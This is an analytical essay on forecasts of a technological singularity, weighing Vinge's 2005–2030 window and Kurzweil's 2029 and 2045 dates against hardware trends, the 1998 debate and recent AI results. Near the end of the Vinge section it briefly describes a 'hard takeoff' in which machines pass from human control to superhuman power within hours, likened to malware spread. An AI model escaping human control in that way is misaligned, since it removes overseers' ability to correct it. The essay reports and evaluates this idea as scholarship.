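# Forecasts of a technological singularity within decades, and the case that they overestimate the pace of progress

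## What the singularity means and which dates were given for it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine or enhanced intelligence drives change faster than unaided humans can follow or predict. People still argue over the dates two writers gave for it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and computer scientist, has forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Critics argue that both men expected too much too soon because they underrated the complexity of the brain, read too much into exponential trends, and repeated an old habit of placing great changes about 25 years ahead. Judging this dispute requires knowing what each forecaster predicted, because the events differ even where the dates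 are close.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, as 1/x does at x = 0, where it has no value. The first person on record as applying it to history is the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is one sentence in a long memoir, in Ulam's wording, and it doesn't mention a date or thinking machines. Ulam placed it directly after von Neumann's worry that civilization might lose interest in abstract science.

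Von Neumann separately considered machines that build better machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas (Muehlhauser, 2012), quotes his 1949 lectures, in which he argued that automata above a certain level of complexity could produce others more complex than themselves, and that the process could become "explosive". Alan Turing thought in 1951 that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip us.

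The statistician I. J. Good turned these hints into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper is mostly about how a brain might work, but its best-known passage, which Vinge (1993) quotes at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

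The last step of Good's argument, the explosion, does not follow from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. If each generation of machines improved on the one before by half as much as the last, gaining 50 points, then 25, then 12.5, the improvements would continue forever without adding up to more than 100 points. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink this quickly, and whether that happens depends on how hard intelligence is to improve.

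In a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge combined von Neumann's term "singularity" with the mechanism Good had described. He observed that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of new technology that it never properly absorbed. He compared the change with the rise of humankind. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster, and a greater intelligence would be faster still. Its arrival would be a point "where our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had already met this problem, since their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they could not describe.

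In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil also emphasized speed, defining the singularity as the stage at which technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. He regarded machines that match human intelligence, and implants that merge machine and human intelligence, as only precursors. Vinge claimed to have only analogies for what comes afterwards, but Kurzweil believed that people can reason usefully about it, much as physicists reason about black holes without having visited one.

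### Four terms that are easy to run together

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can do. Superhuman intelligence exceeds the best humans across that work. Vinge allowed that it might also come from computer networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, or improvements to human biology. He doubted that speed alone would achieve much, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

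An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines, while the singularity is a state of the world in which things change too fast for people to understand. Human-level AI could exist without an explosion if each improvement proved harder than the last. Change could also, at least in principle, become too fast to follow without any single machine that surpasses people at everything.

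The forecasters disagreed about the gaps between these events. Vinge had little doubt that if people could build a machine equal to a human, a better one would come shortly after. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity sixteen years later, in 2045. Vinge's 2030 and Kurzweil's 2045 are therefore dates for different events. Vinge's window is closer to Kurzweil's 2029, but Vinge was predicting greater-than-human intelligence.

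Technology executives spoke more loosely in 2026. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in March that AGI was effectively here, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke in May of the singularity's "foothills". In July, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, points out that these executives used the same terms for different positions. Shivam adds that Altman had been more careful a year earlier, when he described a "larval version" of self-improvement and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code unaided.

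Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quoted Vinge in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) and defined the singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology until people struggle to keep pace. His evidence included AI's new results in mathematics and the output of Anthropic's researchers, who now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. This is evidence of acceleration, but it does not show the superhuman intelligence that Vinge required.

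### A machine that proves theorems but cannot run a household

The definitions differ widely, as one hard case shows. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed it the next day, as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reported.

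AI is doing less well at housework. In September the robotics company Figure sent its humanoid robots into 30 homes they had never seen, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a model that had not first learned from Figure's data on human behavior. That is rapid improvement, but the robots still failed to finish in 44% of trials. Claude and Figure's robots are separate systems, but if a single machine had both records, which definitions would it meet?

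Whether a machine that cannot run a household is human-level AI depends on why it fails. If its hands are clumsy, the failure hardly matters, since folding towels is not intellectual work and a paralyzed person can run a household by telling others what to do. If it cannot plan a week, or forgets what the plumber said on Tuesday, it lacks an ability that ordinary people have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compares working with current AI to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Running a household depends largely on remembering things about it, so a machine with that limitation is not at human level.

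It is also not superhuman in the required sense. Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, so a system that clearly fails at one of them does not meet it, however well it does at the others.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on only one activity, the design of machines. A system that was hopeless at housekeeping could still start one if it were good enough at AI research. Skill at mathematical proofs may carry over to that research. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that such a proof resembles the mathematical optimization used to improve AI models, but also that the talent may not reach far beyond mathematics and code, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

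If pace is what counts for the singularity, the beds are irrelevant. Computers checked the Riemann proof within a day, but mathematicians will need months to learn what is in it. In that one field, at least for now, machines are driving change faster than unaided people can follow. But Kurzweil's definition concerns technical progress at large, and Vinge's requires superhuman intelligence, so on this evidence neither man's singularity has arrived. The same facts do fit a looser definition, such as Clark's.

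Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, whom The Week also quotes, deny that human and machine intelligence can be measured on a single scale. If they are right, a machine could outperform the best humans at most tasks while doing worse than a child at a few, and the year in which AI "reached human level" would depend on which abilities one chose to count. Kurzweil's date of 2029 may therefore pass with both sides claiming to have been right.

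### The dates and their horizons

The horizon of a forecast is the number of years between its making and the date it names.

| Forecaster | Year made | Event | Date named | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By the end of 2000 | Up to 35 years |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | 12 to 37 years |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 | 30 years |
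| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | 24 years |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | 40 years |

Good completed his first draft in April 1963, according to a footnote reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, and counting from then would lengthen his horizon to 37 years. Kurzweil's 2029 appears twice in the table because he had already named that year in 1999, as Orf (2026) recounts in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*. His 2024 sequel keeps both dates, 2029 and 2045, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, so by then the horizons had shrunk to 5 and 21 years. He deserves some credit for not moving the dates, since a forecast that always stays the same distance ahead can never fail.

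The forecasts also differ in confidence. Good claimed only better than even odds. Vinge made a stronger claim, that he would be surprised if the singularity fell outside a 25-year range. Kurzweil gave single years instead of a range.

"Twenty-five years" is shorthand here for a few decades, anywhere from 12 to 40 years. Kurzweil wrote "within a quarter century" in 2005, and other people's forecasts of human-level AI often fall 15 to 25 years ahead. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) borrows the old joke about fusion power and puts superhuman AI 20 years away. The exact number matters less than the suspicion that such a date is close enough to excite an audience but too far off to embarrass the forecaster.

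As of December 2026, Good's date is 26 years past, Vinge's window has four years left, and Kurzweil's dates, 2029 and 2045, are still ahead.

If Altman and Clark are right that the singularity has begun, Kurzweil's second date was nineteen years too late, and he underestimated the pace.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

Vinge and Kurzweil both relied on the steady improvement of computers. That improvement is exponential, meaning that the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. The time it takes to double is its doubling time. If $1,000 buys one unit of computing speed today and the doubling time is one year, the same money buys 2 units after one year, 4 after two, 8 after three and 1,024 after ten. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so ten doublings are about three orders of magnitude. In general, a quantity with a doubling time of *d* years grows by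 a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* years. Kurzweil claimed in 2005 that information technology doubles in power about every year, which would multiply its power by about a thousand in ten years, a million in twenty and a billion in thirty.

When progress is exponential, a six-month error in the doubling time can shift a forecast more than a thousandfold error in the improvement required. A forecaster who expects one doubling a year and thinks a billionfold improvement is needed, or about thirty doublings, will put the date thirty years away. If the improvement needed is actually a thousand times greater, it takes about ten more doublings, and the forecast is ten years too early. If the required improvement was estimated correctly but each doubling takes eighteen months, the wait is forty-five years, and the forecast is fifteen years too early.

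An exponential curve grows by the same percentage every year, so neither 2045 nor any other year is a special point on it. Kurzweil picked 2045 using a threshold he chose himself. He estimated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

### Late, in part, or never

One way a forecast can overestimate the pace of progress is by predicting an event that does happen, but later than expected. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years. According to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue, it took until 1997. Their forecast was off by 29 years, but someone who had concluded in 1970 that a machine would never become champion would have made a worse mistake.

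The singularity may also come only in part, for example if machines transformed mathematics and programming but left most other work much as it was. This outcome is the hardest to score because each side can point to the part that supports its view.

The singularity may also never come. Good's forecast has missed its date, but nobody can yet say whether his machine is late or impossible, and arguments that it will be delayed don't by themselves show that it can't be built. Vinge described what would happen if the singularity were impossible. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The world would have very powerful computers, but nothing in them ever "woke up". He thought people would probably look back on this period as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

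## Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030

Vinge got his dates from the progress of computer hardware. He gave them only a few paragraphs of the 1993 paper and never numbered his premises, but there are four:

1. Computer hardware will keep improving at the steady rate of the past few decades.
2. At that rate it will reach hardware parity, the point at which a computer matches the raw computing capacity of a human brain, between ten and forty years after 1992.
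3. The software for a machine as intelligent as a person will take many false starts, so the machine will come some time after parity and run on hardware substantially more powerful than a brain.
4. Once people can build a machine equal to a human, they will build a better one shortly afterwards.

Vinge took the second premise from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In August 1992 the supercomputer company Thinking Machines held a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", and most of the participants accepted Moravec's estimate. Vinge remarked that people who attend a workshop with that title are unlikely to have much sympathy for arguments against machine intelligence. The participants still disagreed widely. One minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were at most a thousand times slower than the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people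 generally believe, which could make the same computers ten billion times too slow.

Ten to forty years after 1992 is 2002 to 2032. This range for parity nearly matches Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 for superhuman machines, even though his third premise puts the machines later than parity. The early dates are consistent, since parity in 2002 and three years of programming give 2005. But parity in 2032 would be too late for a superhuman machine in 2030, so Vinge must have expected parity well before the end of the range. If it came in the middle, in 2017, programmers would have thirteen years to find the software. Vinge didn't estimate how long they would need.

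The fourth premise, that smarter machines would soon follow human-level ones, has the least support. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, included in Elon University's collection of predictions, Vinge said it was "only a small leap" to imagine this, but being easy to imagine doesn't make it likely. A weak form of the premise is easy to defend, since anyone with a program as intelligent as a person could run it on a faster computer. Vinge called the result "weak superhumanity". But he doubted that speed alone would achieve much, so his forecast depends on machines that also think better, and he gave no separate reason to expect those soon.

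### Four routes that share the same hardware

Vinge was also confident because he saw a thinking computer as only one of four routes to superhuman intelligence, alongside networks, close links between people and computers, and improved biology. He thought that enhancing people was very likely easier than building an artificial mind, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. A PhD with a good workstation, he wrote, could probably get the top score on any existing written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and giving the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural structures. Of the projects he listed, the internet was moving fastest, and he thought it might bring on the singularity first.

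Four routes are better than one only if they can fail separately. Vinge said that the first three depend largely on better hardware, and in comments added in 2003 (reprinted in Vinge, 2013, *Technological Singularity*), he conceded that the biological route also depends on it indirectly. A stall in hardware would therefore delay all four. The extra routes do offer some protection against a failure of software, since enhancing a human brain doesn't require anyone to program a mind from scratch.

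AI has advanced the furthest so far, although Vinge thought it was the harder route to superhuman intelligence. AI systems prove famous theorems, while brain implants are still mainly medical aids for people with paralysis and other conditions.

### What he said would happen by 2023 and by 2030

In the abstract of a paper he presented at the end of March 1993, Vinge wrote that within thirty years we would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly after. That period ended in March 2023. In the body of the paper he went further and predicted that superhuman intelligence would actually be created within thirty years. He acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years. To avoid a date that kept moving, Vinge specified that it would happen between 2005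 and 2030.

The stronger thirty-year claim failed, since nobody had created superhuman intelligence by March 2023. The claim about means is harder to judge. If "means" includes software, that claim failed too. If it refers only to hardware, nobody can tell yet, because someone might still discover a superhuman program in 2029 that a 2023 computer could have run. The window of 2005 to 2030 is the better forecast to judge Vinge by. Its lower bound proved right, though his critics now focus mostly on the upper one.

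Vinge's word "surprised" is also vague. One person might be surprised by an event with one chance in five, another only by an event with one chance in fifty.

### Neurons, chips and the early 2000s

Vinge's main doubt about his forecast in 1993 came from a minority at a workshop who thought neurons might compute far more than people assumed. If they were right, he wrote, we might never see a singularity.

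A hardware gap of ten orders of magnitude would not by itself prevent a singularity. Closing it would take about 33 doublings, or fifty years, from 1992 to 2042, if computers doubled in power every eighteen months. Vinge's case that a singularity might never happen also relied on a failure to automate chip design. Computers still billions of times weaker than a brain might not be able to do that work. Progress would then stop short of parity with the brain, and the hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

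Processor clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, did flatten. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 1.5 billion steps a second at the end of 2000 and 3.8 billion in late 2004, but twenty years later the fastest reached only about 6 billion. By 2006, clock speeds showed the flattening Vinge had warned of, at about the time he described. But they flattened because faster chips ran too hot, which was not the cause he had given. In 2005 Intel and AMD responded by putting two processors on a single desktop chip, and chipmakers have kept adding more.

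Thinking Machines had used many processors in parallel from the start. Hillis, who co-founded the company in 1983, developed the idea as a doctoral student, and most supercomputers now work this way. One of the company's machines headed the first TOP500 ranking in June 1993, at about 60 billion calculations a second. El Capitan, which took first place in November 2024, performs about 1.7 quintillion, roughly thirty million times as many. The record doubled about once a year until 2013 and about every two years from then until 2024. Growth in total computing power has therefore also slowed, but a decade later than Vinge feared, and it has not stopped.

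Chipmakers also managed the growing complexity of design. Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors in 2000, and Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip had 208 billion in 2024. Engineers specify what a chip should do, and software turns much of the specification into circuits, places them and connects them. In a mailing-list debate about Vinge's ideas (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Damien Sullivan described the resulting loop, in which engineers use one generation of chips to design the next, faster one. He doubted that anyone could have built the chips of 1998 without their predecessors.

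So the failure Vinge described did not happen, but his doubt about neurons is still unresolved. A 30-million-fold gain is about seven and a half orders of magnitude. If the shortfall really was ten orders of magnitude, the fastest computers of 2024 were still about 300 times too slow. At one doubling every two years, computers would be fast enough around 2041. The remaining gap matters only if a machine needs as much computing power as the brain to match its intelligence.

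### Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law

By 1998 Vinge was more worried about software. In his replies to a group of commentators, he proposed, half in jest, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Under the counterpoint, the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each thousandfold improvement in hardware would add just three units to software's effectiveness, so exponential progress in hardware would give linear progress in software.

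Vinge admitted that he had no unit for the effectiveness of software, so nobody can test the rule as it stands. The rule also supports a weaker conclusion than he wanted, because linear progress would eventually reach any fixed level if hardware kept improving exponentially. To rule out the singularity, the gains would have to be tiny or hardware would have to stop improving.

Vinge still took seriously the possibility that the singularity would not happen. Later in 1998 he ranked the possible outcomes. He put a very abrupt singularity in networks of small, widely distributed processors first, and no singularity at all second, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. In 2003 he called the software problem the strongest argument against the singularity and said that his original paper had missed it. Since he ranked failure second, it would presumably not astonish him, so the word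 "surprised" in his forecast should not be read as anything close to certainty.

He also suggested watching how engineers built their largest systems. If they went on specifying every step, he would bet on the counterpoint, but if they turned to unpredictable methods borrowed from biology, he thought the singularity was likely. In that case, the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe as animals in ten or fifteen years. Citing Lassie, he said he thought people would accept such systems even where lives were at stake, since they had relied on animals before.

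This was a good call. Fourteen years later, in 2012, a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the strongest AI systems since then have been neural networks. Engineers train these networks on examples instead of writing out their rules, and often cannot predict what the networks will do. For many purposes, programmers have found a way around the problem of software complexity without solving it, as Vinge feared they would have to.

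### Jobs and other symptoms

Vinge also expected machines to take over ever higher-level jobs on the way to the singularity, leaving truly productive work to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". His examples in 1993 were programs for algebra and engineering drawing. As he predicted, automation has since reached higher-level work, and AI now writes software and proves theorems.

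He also predicted "true" technological unemployment, and explained in 1998 that he meant a persistent loss of work rather than jobs moving between sectors. Nothing on that scale has happened yet. Another sign he named in 1998 was an end to crippling shortages of scientists and engineers at the most effective research organizations. AI companies were still competing for scarce talent in 2025. Sam Altman said in June of that year that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

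Finally, Vinge thought that radical ideas were spreading faster. When he began writing, his ideas took decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 they seemed to take about eighteen months. He acknowledged that the reason might be that he was losing his imagination with age.

These symptoms are weak evidence even where they have appeared. One would expect machines to take over skilled work if AI were on the way to superhuman intelligence, but also if it were about to level off permanently somewhat below the best humans. The rise of trained networks is better evidence, because Vinge had said in advance which outcome would count against his forecast.

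### The objections of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. Good and Moravec, whose work Vinge had drawn on, were invited but did not comment. Vinge replied to each commentator, and a two-week public debate followed.

In *Singularity*, a post to the debate, Hanson (1998) objected mainly to the speed of Vinge's forecast. He granted that superhuman machines might well appear eventually and that nobody could say much about the world a billion years from now, but he thought Vinge was squeezing that billion years into a few decades, plus a few years for the machines to transform the world. Vinge had supported his forecast by comparing the change to the rise of humankind and extending the comparison to computers that run simulations faster than people can. Hanson took this to mean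 that faster processors bring faster progress. He doubted it because progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and because computers had become vastly faster over the last century with little effect on the rate of progress.

Hal Finney, another participant, answered that computers might have to pass some threshold before they made a difference, and that in 1998 they were still too weak. That is possible, but one could use the same argument to excuse any lack of results until computers reach the threshold. Hanson replied that even if computers came to dominate the economy, and it then grew as fast as computing power, it would double perhaps every two years. He wasn't sure that this was fast enough for Vinge.

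Eliezer Yudkowsky, a younger enthusiast, had tried to supply the missing mechanism. He imagined computers doing the research to make computers faster, and taking two years to double their speed. They would then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point speed would become infinite. Hanson replied that the number of people working on computer hardware had grown for half a century without a proportional fall in the doubling time; the extra effort had gone into keeping the pace steady. Yudkowsky said he had meant the calculation as an illustration, not a realistic scenario.

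Max More, a philosopher, questioned whether the first superhuman machine would come soon. He thought human-level AI quite plausible, but he didn't see why superhuman intelligence should follow quickly or almost automatically, since people have had human-level intelligence for a long time without working out how to raise it. This objection challenges Vinge's fourth premise, but Vinge more or less changed the subject. He replied that most people he met found human-level AI harder to believe in than the step beyond it, and he described how the human-level machine might fail to appear. He set out Murphy's Counterpoint in the same reply.

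Alexander Chislenko questioned extrapolation in general, saying that at any time people pay most attention to whichever quantity is about to peak. Forecasters had once watched population and then energy use, and growth in both had slowed. They moved on to space travel, then turned to computing before space travel slowed. Vinge agreed, but thought computing power deserved special attention because it has a plausible connection with intelligence. That is a good reason to watch computing power, but it doesn't explain why computing power should keep growing.

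The debate produced little about the dates themselves. Hanson eventually gave up, complaining that Vinge had "dramatic opinions" about timing and would not elaborate on or defend them. Vinge said he suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy some inner need, and he warned that any thinker who denies such a bias is deceiving himself.

### Standing by 2030

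Vinge never changed his forecast range of 2005 to 2030. In 2003 he still thought it reasonable. *The Singularity* (Zorpette, Horgan and colleagues, 2008), a special report in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, followed a series of mostly sceptical essays with a closing piece by Vinge, in which he still forecast superhuman intelligence by 2030, barring a catastrophe. He repeated this in an interview, *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (Ottinger, 2011), and gave world nuclear war as an example of such a catastrophe.

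The sceptics in the report included Gordon Moore, of Moore's law, who didn't expect a singularity for a long time and admitted that he didn't know why he felt that way. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that it would happen in the next couple of centuries. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, expected human-level machines eventually but strongly suspected that they would not come before 2030. He also raised the possibility that computation is the wrong way to think about what brains do. Vinge conceded that such a basic mistake about thought could stop the whole enterprise, but added that the relevant research went well beyond formal computation. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to forecasting by extrapolation, and Vinge conceded that using trends for outright forecasts invites embarrassment. Vinge kept his original date but now claimed only that the trends made a singularity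 possible, a much weaker claim than in 1993, when he based his thirty-year forecast largely on hardware.

Vinge (2010) gave a more definite reason in *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk. He correctly observed that supercomputers had reached petaflops, or quadrillions of calculations a second, and that hardware still seemed to be on Moravec's schedule. John Horgan, a science journalist and one of the sceptics of 2008, had estimated from a simple count of synapses that the brain performs ten quadrillion operations a second, and thought that supercomputers might pass this within a decade. Japan's K computer did so in 2011. On that estimate, which is disputed, hardware matched the brain fifteen years ago, and the years since have been the period of false starts in Vinge's third premise.

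Vinge, who died in March 2024 according to the podcaster Mark Pesce, left conflicting advice on how to judge his forecast. In 2011 he told Gizmodo that the singularity would be "very obvious" (*Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*). That would be true of what he called a hard takeoff, in which machines pass from human control to superhuman power within a few hundred hours. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity* quotes his reasons for thinking this possible, which were the speed at which malicious software can spread and the comparison with the rise of humans among the animals. A soft takeoff would take years or decades, and in the notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) he said that people might then disagree about when it had begun and ended. In that case, people could still disagree at the end of 2030 about whether his forecast was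 right.

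## How Kurzweil calculated 2029 and 2045

Unlike Vinge, who borrowed his hardware estimate and never put a number on the software, Kurzweil published equations, a fitted curve and a list of dates, so anyone can check his arithmetic. Both of his forecasts start from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies grow exponentially and that their rate of growth itself rises. He argues that this happens because each generation of tools helps people make the next, the loop that Sullivan had described in chip design. He also applies the law to evolution and to technology in general, but he derives the dates from computing, where progress is easiest to measure.

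### Computers that help to build computers

Kurzweil derived the law in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. He used two quantities that change with time, *t*. *V* is price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, in calculations per second (cps). *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

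V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and the solution is

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. Knowledge grows in proportion to the amount people already have, like money at compound interest, and computing power grows with it. This is ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling time that never changes.

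Kurzweil's data showed something faster. By his reckoning, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it and every year by 2005. To get a shrinking doubling time he added the resources that people devote to computing, *N*, and assumed that these grow exponentially too:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t))

The exponent now contains an exponential of its own, so Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth.

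Kurzweil assumes that computing power is merely proportional to knowledge, and he calls this conservative because inventions tend to multiply each other's effects. That seems fair. But his assumption that the rate of discovery is proportional to computing power is much bolder, because it implies that new knowledge never gets harder to find. If computers four times as powerful produced discoveries only twice as fast, knowledge would grow with the square of time, and each doubling would take longer than the last. The exponential growth in his model depends on exact proportionality, which he assumed and did not measure.

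Kurzweil's treatment of resources is also doubtful. In his model, ten times the spending means ten times the growth rate. He expected spending on computing to rise about tenfold between 2005 and 2030, which would cut a doubling time of one year to about five weeks, but he did not include such a speedup in his dates. Hanson pointed out in 1998 that decades of adding engineers had only kept the doubling time steady. The equations show how a double exponential could arise, but Kurzweil's dates come from a curve he fitted to the data.

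### Very fast, but never infinite

A double exponential has no singularity in the mathematical sense, since it has a finite value at every date. Growth becomes infinite in a finite time if knowledge grows as a power of itself greater than 1:

dW/dt = W^a, with a > 1

If a = 2 and W starts at 1, the solution is W = 1/(1 − t). Knowledge reaches 2 at t = ½, 4 at t = ¾ and 8 at t = ⅞. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many occur before t = 1, when the formula breaks down. Yudkowsky's imaginary computers of 1998 follow the same pattern.

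Kurzweil considered such equations in the appendix and rejected them. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and he thought the data fitted a double exponential better. He also gave a second route to it, in which knowledge spreads through a network whose value to each user rises with the logarithm of the network's size:

dW/dt = W + W ln W

The logarithm keeps the growth under control. If W rises from a million to a trillion, its percentage growth rate roughly doubles. Under dW/dt = W², the growth rate would become a million times higher. (Kurzweil's stated solution, W = exp(e^t), is slightly wrong for this equation, but the correct one is also a double exponential.)

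Like a plain exponential, then, the curve has no special year, and 2045 depends on the threshold that Kurzweil chose.

### The curve and its dates

In Kurzweil (2001), *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, an essay that came before the book, he plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by the speed that $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. On a logarithmic scale steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his points curved upwards. He fitted this formula to them and used it again in 2005:

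S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

*S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. In 1900 the exponent of 10 is 6 − 11 = −5, which gives one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000 it is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, which gives about 2.5 billion a second.

For 2005, the fraction (year − 1900)/100 is 1.05. Raising 20.40/6.00, which is 3.4, to the power 1.05 gives about 3.61. Multiplying by 6 gives 21.7, and subtracting 11 leaves 10.7, so $1,000 should have bought about 10^10.7 cps, or 49 billion. The same steps give the other years:

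| Year | cps per $1,000 on the curve | Doubling time on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 10^0.1 | 2.2 years |
| 2005 | 10^10.7 | 1.1 years |
| 2023 | 10^16.0 | 0.9 years |
| 2026 | 10^17.0 | 0.9 years |
| 2045 | 10^24.4 | 0.7 years |
| 2049 | 10^26.2 | 0.7 years |

Kurzweil put the capacity of a human brain at 10^16 cps. From the curve, he estimated that $1,000 would buy that capacity in about 2023 and one cent would buy it in about 2037. In about 2049, $1,000 would buy 10^26 cps, the capacity of ten billion brains.

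Because Kurzweil's curve is so steep, errors about the brain seem to matter little. In the appendix he estimated that a more detailed simulation, down to the behaviour of each connection between neurons, would take 10^19 cps. That is a thousand times more, but on his curve it delays the date by less than nine years. In 2001 he wrote that even errors of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by relatively few years. This is true only if growth keeps speeding up as he expected. At one doubling every two years, a thousandfold error would delay the date by twenty years.

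### What $1,000 buys now

The curve's value for the start of 2026 is 1.1 × 10^17 cps. Comparing it with real hardware requires a definition of a calculation, because a chip's speed depends on how many bits each number has. A chip that handles 16-bit numbers can usually do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Scientists often need 64 bits, but AI programs work well with 16 or fewer.

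Using low precision here is reasonable because Kurzweil did something similar. In his 2001 essay he explained that his figures from 2000 onwards assumed the simple calculations used in neural networks. He thought specialised hardware, a category that includes AI chips, could perform these at least a hundred times more cheaply than an ordinary processor.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calculated the average performance per dollar of the AI chips that companies bought each quarter. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second (operations multiplied by the number of bits in each). Dividing by 16 for 16-bit precision and multiplying by 1,000 gives about 9 × 10^13 calculations per second for $1,000. Kurzweil's curve is about 1,250 times too high for the end of 2025, and it passed this level in 2016.

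Other choices of chip and precision change the size of the gap:

| Hardware and price | Precision | cps per $1,000 | How many times higher the curve is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AI chip, end of 2025 | 16-bit | 9 × 10^13 | 1,250 |
| Average AI chip, end of 2025 | 8-bit | 1.8 × 10^14 | 630 |
| Google's TPU v6e, at Google's own cost | 16-bit | 2.3 × 10^14 | 490 |
| RTX 5090 graphics card at $2,000 | 32-bit | 5 × 10^13 | 2,100 |
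| RTX 5090 graphics card at $2,000 | 4-bit | 1.7 × 10^15 | 65 |
| RTX 5090 graphics card at $4,982 | 4-bit | 6.7 × 10^14 | 160 |

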